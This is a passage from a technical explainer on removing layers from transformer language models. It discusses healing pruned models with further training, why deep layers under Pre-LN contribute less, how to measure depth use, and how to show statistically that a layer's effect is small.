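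The same training raised the intact model's average by only 0.4 points, so the recovery is not a general benefit of extra training. This comparison doesn't rule out that the pruned model relearned the format, since the intact model already knew it. But format is an unlikely explanation for the MMLU score, because training the pruned model on MMLU's own practice questions brought it to only 58.9 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.7 percent after training on Alpaca and 67.5 percent after training on Dolly, another instruction dataset. Training on the MMLU questions also left the HellaSwag score at 27.1 percent, close to guessing.

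In the 2026 version, Lu and colleagues extend the method to Llama-3-70B, where they report gains of 4.34 to 9.59 percent over existing pruning methods. These gains compare pruned models with each other, so they don't measure how far the pruned model remains from the intact one.

### Weaker recovery on written answers

Shrestha and colleagues tested the same healed models on multiple-choice and written tasks. They removed about a quarter of the layers by Block Influence, then used QLoRA to train the pruned model on the intact model's answers to instruction prompts. The table shows how much of the intact model's score each pruned model kept after training with prompts from Dolci, a collection of about 90,000 examples. The averages cover seven classification tests, scored by likelihood, and four generative tests: GSM8K, XSum and two sets of Python problems.

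| Model | Classification | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 63.4% |
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 46.8% |

Guessing inflates the classification column, since a model that guessed on all seven tests would keep about half of Llama's average. After subtracting chance, Llama's 90 percent becomes about 84 percent, still well above its 63 percent on the generative tests. A similar Llama would look largely recovered on the tests that Lu and colleagues used, so their results are compatible with these.

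The source of the training answers also matters. When Shrestha and colleagues trained the pruned Llama on Dolci's original answers instead of its own, it kept 87.8 percent of its score on classification but only 32.2 percent on the generative tests. More than half of the generative difference between the two sets of answers came from XSum, where the model kept 7 percent of its score with the original answers and 75 percent with its own. Because the prompts were the same, the original answers plausibly changed how the model writes summaries. A low score after further training can reflect the training data as well as the missing layers.

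To give recovery a better chance, the researchers then trained all the remaining weights on GSM8K itself. The intact models generated eight answers to each of 7,473 training problems, and the pruned models trained for two passes on 90 percent of these answers.

| Model | Layers removed | Before training | Best after training | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% |
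| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | – | 11.3% | 46.1% |

The models had ample practice with the format in this setup, and for Qwen the researchers had chosen the layers by their effect on GSM8K training problems. An unfamiliar format is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

One-token arithmetic gives more direct evidence of a lost function because the model doesn't have to write out a solution. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy to 29 percent, and training on the intact model's answers recovered only part of the loss. Llama lost less than the others but still ended at about 50 percent, down from 60 percent when intact.

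### Minitron and larger budgets

One pruned model, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, received much more training. It has half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers. After pruning, its developers trained it on about 94 billion tokens by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's predictions. Shrestha and colleagues then trained it further on self-generated Dolci answers. It scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K and 15.3 percent on MBPP+, a set of Python problems, which they report as 49.2 and 34.3 percent of the original performance. Its accuracy on one-token arithmetic also remained well below the original model's 58 percent.

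The GSM8K ratio implies an original score of about 49 percent, far below the 79.3 percent of the instruction-tuned Llama in the previous table, so the two experiments use different baselines. Minitron also differs in how many layers it lost, how its developers chose them and how they trained it. Shrestha and colleagues treat it only as suggestive evidence. They note that the developers report stronger results after further training on math, code and instructions, which the public version did not receive. Large-scale distillation alone did not restore this model's reasoning, but more training stages might do better.

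### Attempts to restore longer thinking

Wang and colleagues point out that earlier reports of successful healing mostly used simpler tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag. They used MATH500, GPQA Diamond and AIME24 to test whether training could restore the gains that reasoning models get from thinking longer. They trained pruned versions of Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B on 1,000 worked solutions, either with LoRA or by updating all the weights. They also trained all the weights of the pruned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 solutions.

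The full run on 10,000 examples worked best. It helped Qwen3-8B most when two or three layers were missing, but the model still scored far below the original, and the gap widened as the thinking budget grew. With one layer missing, the gains were small and inconsistent. The LoRA runs did worse, even though the researchers picked the best of five learning rates for each test using the score on that test.

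s1.1-7B is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the same 1,000 solutions that Wang and colleagues used for healing. Those examples taught the intact model to reason at length, but they did not restore the gains from longer thinking after pruning. If pruning had only disrupted the habit of writing long solutions, the same examples would probably have restored more of the lost performance.

Wang and colleagues suggest that recovery would require a broad shift in the weights, which fine-tuning is unlikely to produce. They did not test this explanation directly, and they say large-scale retraining might succeed.

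### Why failed recovery does not prove a layer irreplaceable

Calling a layer irreplaceable means claiming that no training of the remaining layers could restore the score. A failed run shows only that one combination of data, method and budget didn't restore it. The budgets here were very small compared with original training. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The Alpaca set is less than a millionth of that, and Minitron's 94 billion tokens are about 0.6 percent.

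The GSM8K results show that one failed run can be misleading. With eight layers missing, Llama reached 60.1 percent after QLoRA training on general Dolci prompts, so the 51.5 percent it reached after full training on GSM8K was not the limit of what its remaining 24 layers can do. Shrestha and colleagues also trained Mistral with seven layers missing, first on Dolci and then on GSM8K with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. It reached 28.5 percent, far above the 11.3 percent from supervised training with eight layers missing, though the score fell sharply when they continued past 1,500 steps. The researchers say that their experiments do not establish that recovery is impossible.

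An engineer can reasonably keep a layer if the model would need too much training to recover from its removal. Failure to recover shows only that the stated training could not replace the layer. The more training a model needs to recover, the less evidence its recovery provides about the removed layers, because enough training could teach a shallower model the task from scratch.

### Reporting healing with a control

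A report on a healed model should give the score before and after healing, and should include an intact model that received the same training. Suppose the scores are:

| | Before training | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70 | 74 |
| Layers removed | 40 | 66 |

The healed model is only 4 points below the original, but 8 points below an intact model with the same training. If the training had instead lowered the intact model to 66, the healed model would match it, and the training data would be a likely cause of the 4-point shortfall. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning mainly caused the model to drift in their one-layer results. Training an intact Qwen3-8B on the same 10,000 examples would help to test this.

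The control does not show how much of the 26-point recovery came from repair, from relearning, or from practice with the format. The intact model gained 4 points, but the pruned model may have gained more than that from practice with the format, because pruning had disrupted its ability to use it. Separating these effects requires running the experiments described earlier and scoring the models on tasks that do not resemble the healing data.

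The report should also state the number of training tokens, the source of the answers, which weights the experimenter trained, and whether the training data overlaps with the test. The experimenter should choose the learning rate and stopping point using questions that aren't in the test, and tune the control as much as the pruned model.

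## Testing whether a layer contributes little

Some layers may contribute little. The best evidence for this comes from measuring how much each layer of an intact model changes the residual stream, tracing how later layers use that change, and training models in ways that alter how they use their depth. Benchmark scores after layer removal are weaker evidence.

### Normalization and the growing residual stream

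Most current language models normalize the residual stream before each attention part or MLP reads it, as well as before the unembedding. In simplified form, a layer then computes

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(LN(x(l)))

where LN is layer normalization. This arrangement is known as Pre-LN. The original transformer used Post-LN, which normalizes the sum after the addition. Post-LN keeps the stream at a constant size, but *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) notes that it can weaken the training signal in deep networks.

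Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that Pre-LN is the root cause of weak deep layers, developing an explanation that also appears in *Mix-LN* (2024). The argument has four steps:

1. Each layer reads a normalized vector, so the size of its update depends on its weights and not on the size of the stream.
2. The updates accumulate, so the stream's variance (roughly, the average squared size of its entries) grows with depth.
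3. An update of a given size turns a large vector less than a small one.
4. Normalization divides the stream by its standard deviation σ, so when σ is large, a small change in the stream hardly changes what the layer reads or writes.

The last step follows from the derivative of the layer's output with respect to its input:

I + (∂f/∂LN(x)) · (∂LN(x)/∂x)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The final factor shrinks in proportion to 1/σ, so the derivative approaches I as the stream grows.

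Suppose the residual stream starts with length 1 and every layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to it. The first update turns the stream by 45 degrees. After 24 updates the stream has length √25 = 5, and the next update turns it by only about 11 degrees.

Sun and colleagues say the variance grows exponentially, but they prove only that the growth is between linear and exponential. Exponential growth would require deeper layers to write ever larger updates, and updates that grow as fast as the stream continue to turn the stream by the same angle. The explanation therefore works better if the stream grows more slowly, as in the example.

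Measurements on trained models generally fit the explanation. Sun and colleagues found that angular distances approached zero across the final third of Llama-2-13B, and that nearly half of Qwen3-8B's layers were less than 0.2 from the layer before, though a distance of 0.2 is still a turn of 36 degrees. In Llama-2-7B, the derivatives of the deeper layers came close to the identity when averaged over tokens, but averaging could hide effects with opposite signs on different tokens.

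To test the cause directly, they trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where normalization was applied. The deep layers produced similar vectors under Pre-LN, and the early layers did under Post-LN. *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping* (Zhang and He, 2020) had reported a related contrast in BERT, an earlier language model. As training went on, each upper layer's input and output became nearly alike under Pre-LN but stayed different under Post-LN.

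A layer can matter even if its derivative is close to the identity. In the two-number model from earlier, a layer that adds 2 to every input has a derivative of exactly I, yet skipping it flips the answer. Comparing updates with the current stream also makes late updates look less important than they are in the final sum. In the right-angle example, the first and last updates both have length 1 and make up equal parts of the final vector. Sun and colleagues write that deeper layers contribute less "but not nothing".

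LayerNorm Scaling multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l to slow the growth of the residual stream's variance. In a 130-million-parameter model, it held the final layer's variance to about 25, compared with up to 175 under ordinary Pre-LN. It also lowered the perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter model from 17.02 to 15.71, and the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens from 2.69 to 2.50.

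The models in each comparison had the same number of layers and were trained on the same data, so ordinary training had not made the best use of the layers. But a lower loss doesn't show that the deep layers caused the improvement. Multiplying their inputs by 1/√l also tends to make their updates smaller.

### What the second half of a model does

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined several Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. They ran most of the main tests on Llama-3.1-70B with ten GSM8K problems. One test used a logit lens, which applies the model's output stage to the residual stream after an earlier layer.

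| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Length of each layer's update, divided by the length of the stream | Fairly steady in the first half, with a sharp drop near the middle and a rise in the last few layers |
| Change in later layers' updates when one layer is skipped | Much smaller for layers in the second half |
| Change in output probabilities, including the current token's, when one layer is skipped | Substantial for layers in both halves |
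| Change at later tokens when a layer is skipped only at earlier ones | Very small for the second half, apart from some layers near the top |
| Agreement between the logit lens and the final prediction | Starts to rise sharply near the middle |

These results indicate that layers in the second half are underused in the sense that they compute little that later layers or later tokens use. Instead, these layers mostly adjust the prediction of the next token, largely independently of one another. For each pair of layers, the researchers took the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, so a dependence at a single token would still have counted. However, the ten problems they tested may not include every rare use of a layer.

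In the same experiments, skipping these layers changes the prediction of the current token, which counts against the claim that they do nothing. Refining probabilities can decide the answer, although Csordás and colleagues call it seemingly wasteful to devote half a model to this when only the top few probabilities matter in use. Gupta and colleagues found that models often choose among the options of a multiple-choice question in their later layers.

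Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems make a model use deeper layers. They defined a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e on later tokens:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect. If layers 1, 2 and 3 have effects of 6, 3 and 1, the score is (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1)/10 = 1.5. In tests with 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with the difficulty of competition problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question.

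The researchers then trained linear maps to predict each layer of Qwen2.5-14B from each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. They caution that this result comes from one pair of models. Qwen3-32B was an exception to the general pattern because it used all its layers and its early layers mattered less than its late ones.

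### Later tests of depth use

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly found that larger models effectively used roughly the same fraction of their depth as smaller ones. The fraction did not rise for harder tasks or in models trained to write long chains of thought. Wang and colleagues found that such models can lose much of their ability at contest mathematics when a single layer is removed. A model can therefore depend on a layer for long reasoning without using more of its depth by these measures.

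In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters from scratch and repeated several of the depth tests. They compared ordinary training with LayerNorm Scaling and with two methods that grow a model from a few layers by inserting copies into the middle during training. On a variable-assignment task, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also damaged the grown models more.

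LayerNorm Scaling did not increase depth use in these experiments. The scaled models had lower depth scores than the ordinary ones and reached their best accuracy at earlier layers. At 1.7 billion parameters, scaling also did not improve loss (1.97, compared with 1.96 without it). This weakens the case that scaling works by making deep layers more useful, though it doesn't refute the explanation based on stream growth.

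The best grown model had the same loss as the ordinary one, 1.96, but solved 18.59 percent of a set of math word problems, compared with 13.75 percent for the ordinary model. After both models were trained further on mathematical text, the gap narrowed to 24.60 percent against 23.28. Weak use of late layers is therefore partly a result of how people train transformers. Greater use of depth seems to help with some reasoning tasks, though only modestly after further training.

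### Robustness that training builds in

A model can also learn to tolerate missing layers while every layer remains useful. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019) introduced LayerDrop, which skips each layer at random during training, usually with a probability of 0.2. The model has to predict well with many different combinations of layers, so an engineer can later remove layers without retraining. The table gives perplexities on WikiText-103, another set of Wikipedia articles.

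| Model | Layers | Perplexity | Text used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16 | 18.7 | Test set |
| LayerDrop | 16 | 18.3 | Test set |
| LayerDrop, every other layer removed | 8 | 20.78 | Validation set |
| LayerDrop | 40 | 17.7 | Test set |

Removing half the layers raised perplexity by roughly 14 percent, although the two scores come from different parts of the dataset. That is a small loss for such a large cut, but it means the removed layers were still helping. The 40-layer model also did better than the 16-layer one. A model can therefore tolerate losing layers even when those layers improve its performance.

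Language models aren't usually trained with LayerDrop, but Pre-LN may give them some of the same tolerance. When Zhang and He randomly dropped half of BERT's layers during training, the Pre-LN version ended with a slightly higher validation loss, while the Post-LN version did much worse.

### Showing that an effect is small

Finding no significant change in score after removing a layer is not evidence that the effect is small, because the benchmark may have too few questions to detect a larger one. An equivalence test assumes that removal changes the score by at least a stated tolerance, then checks whether the data rule this out.

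1. Before removing anything, choose the tolerance δ from the purpose of the claim. An engineer might use the largest loss that the gain in speed would justify.
2. Compare the intact and shortened models question by question, and calculate the change in accuracy and its standard error, using the formula for paired answers given earlier.
3. Calculate the 90 percent interval, which is the change plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.
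4. If the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ, conclude that removal changes the score by less than δ.

This is the same as running two one-sided tests, one against a loss of δ or more and one against a gain of δ or more, each with a 5 percent error rate. Claiming that a layer is dispensable requires only the first test, but claiming that it has little effect on the score requires both.

In this invented example, the tolerance is a 2-point drop in accuracy. Removing the layer turns 5.5 percent of answers from right to wrong and 4.5 percent from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 1 point whatever the number of questions.

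| Questions | Newly wrong | Newly right | 90% interval for the change, in points | Ordinary test at the 5% level | Change shown to be under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11 | 9 | −4.7 to +2.7 | Not significant | No |
| 2,000 | 110 | 90 | −2.2 to +0.2 | Not significant | No |
| 6,000 | 330 | 270 | −1.7 to −0.3 | Significant | Yes |

With 200 questions, someone could report "no significant difference" even though the loss might be more than 4 points. With 6,000, the difference is significant but small enough to meet the tolerance. The most useful report gives the estimate and the upper bound, for example "accuracy fell by 1.0 point, with a 95 percent upper bound of 1.7 points".

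If a tenth of the answers flip and the tolerance is 2 points, about 2,100 questions give an 80 percent chance of passing when removal truly has no effect on accuracy. If removal truly lowers accuracy by 1 point, the same chance requires about 6,200 questions.

If removing a layer breaks none of n answers, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Zero failures on 150 rare facts are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 2 percent.

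The bound applies only to the kind of question in the test. For the pruned Qwen3-8B of Wang and colleagues, even a very tight bound on MMLU would not have applied to contest mathematics. If a claim covers several tasks, the layer has to pass the test on each one. The bound also has to come from questions that were not used to choose the layer.

### Whether the extra depth was wasted

The claim of wasted compute, as noted earlier, requires a comparison with a shallower model trained from scratch. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so there are several fair ways to compare a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one. Leaving aside the embeddings and the output stage, they are:

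| 24-layer model | What matches the 32-layer model | What a tie would show |
|---|---|---|
| Same width, same tokens | Training data | The extra eight layers brought no measurable benefit |
| Same width, a third more tokens | Compute | More data would have been as good a use of the compute |
| About 15 percent wider, same tokens | Parameters and approximate compute | Wider layers would have been as good a use of the parameters |

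The models tie if they pass an equivalence test, with several training runs for each model and equal tuning effort. The result may change with the training budget.

Removing layers from a trained model cannot replace comparing it with a shallow model trained from the start, because the remaining layers learned their weights while the removed ones were present. An ordinary deep model may fail after removal because it has never run without those layers, even if the shallow model would do well. Fan and colleagues found that ordinary transformers performed poorly when pruned.

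The error can also go the other way if the removed layers helped the remaining ones learn, because the pruned model would then do better than a shallow model trained alone. Fan and colleagues removed half the layers from a 12-layer RoBERTa trained with LayerDrop and fine-tuned the result on each task. It scored 82.9 percent on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, while a six-layer model trained from scratch scored 82.3. On a question-answering test, the pruned model did slightly worse, scoring 89.4 against 89.7. Training the pruned model used more compute than training the shallow one, so this is not a matched test of whether the extra depth was wasted.

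The broader evidence suggests that depth usually helps. Across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted better performance even after they controlled for the width of the residual stream and the MLPs. But the models also differed in training data and training length, which the regression did not control for.

The clearest evidence of waste comes from Kapl and colleagues, whose grown models trained 1.29 times as fast as ordinary ones and reached about the same loss. At least at that scale, the full depth was unnecessary for part of training. The grown models still ended at full depth, so the experiment does not show that a shallower final model would have been as good.

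### One layer through every measurement

The table shows invented results for layer 22 of a 32-layer model. The experimenter set the tolerances in advance at 1 point on MMLU and 2 points on every other test. Ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals.

| Measurement | Result | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Block Influence | 0.02, among the lowest | The layer barely turns the residual stream |
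| MMLU by likelihood, 14,042 questions | −0.4 points (−0.7 to 0.0) | It is dispensable for MMLU scored this way |
| Written math answers, 2,000 problems | −6.0 points (−7.3 to −4.7) | It is not dispensable for these problems, and so not for all tasks |
| Same problems, with the layer's average update in its place | −4.0 points (−5.2 to −2.8) | Its average update cannot fully replace it on math |
| Loss on ordinary text and on answer digits | Up 0.01 and 0.30 nats | The damage is concentrated on answer digits |
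| Share of right answers lost, rare facts minus common facts | 1 point (−2 to +4) | Any extra loss on rare facts is probably under 4 points, but the test does not establish equality within 2 |
| Effect on the answer margin | Direct 0.9 logits, total 0.3 | It is active in the intact model, and later changes offset much of its direct effect |
| Removal with layer 25 | Margin falls by 0.3 and 0.4 separately, 1.6 together | Its small total effect depends on layer 25 being present |
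| Math after healing, compared with an intact model given the same training | −1.0 point (−1.9 to −0.1) | The remaining layers can learn to do these problems without it |
| 31-layer model trained from scratch with the same compute | Loss 0.002 higher (−0.003 to +0.007) | At this budget, having 32 layers instead of 31 lowers the loss by at most about 0.007 |

The last row concerns depth in general and not layer 22, because a model trained with 31 layers has no particular layer missing.

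These results don't show that layer 22 contributes little. To support that claim, the losses from removing the layer without healing would have to stay within tolerance on every test, including the written math problems. The layer's direct effect would also have to be small, and removing it together with other layers would have to do little more damage than removing those layers alone. The claim would then hold for the tasks tested in that model, up to the bounds measured.
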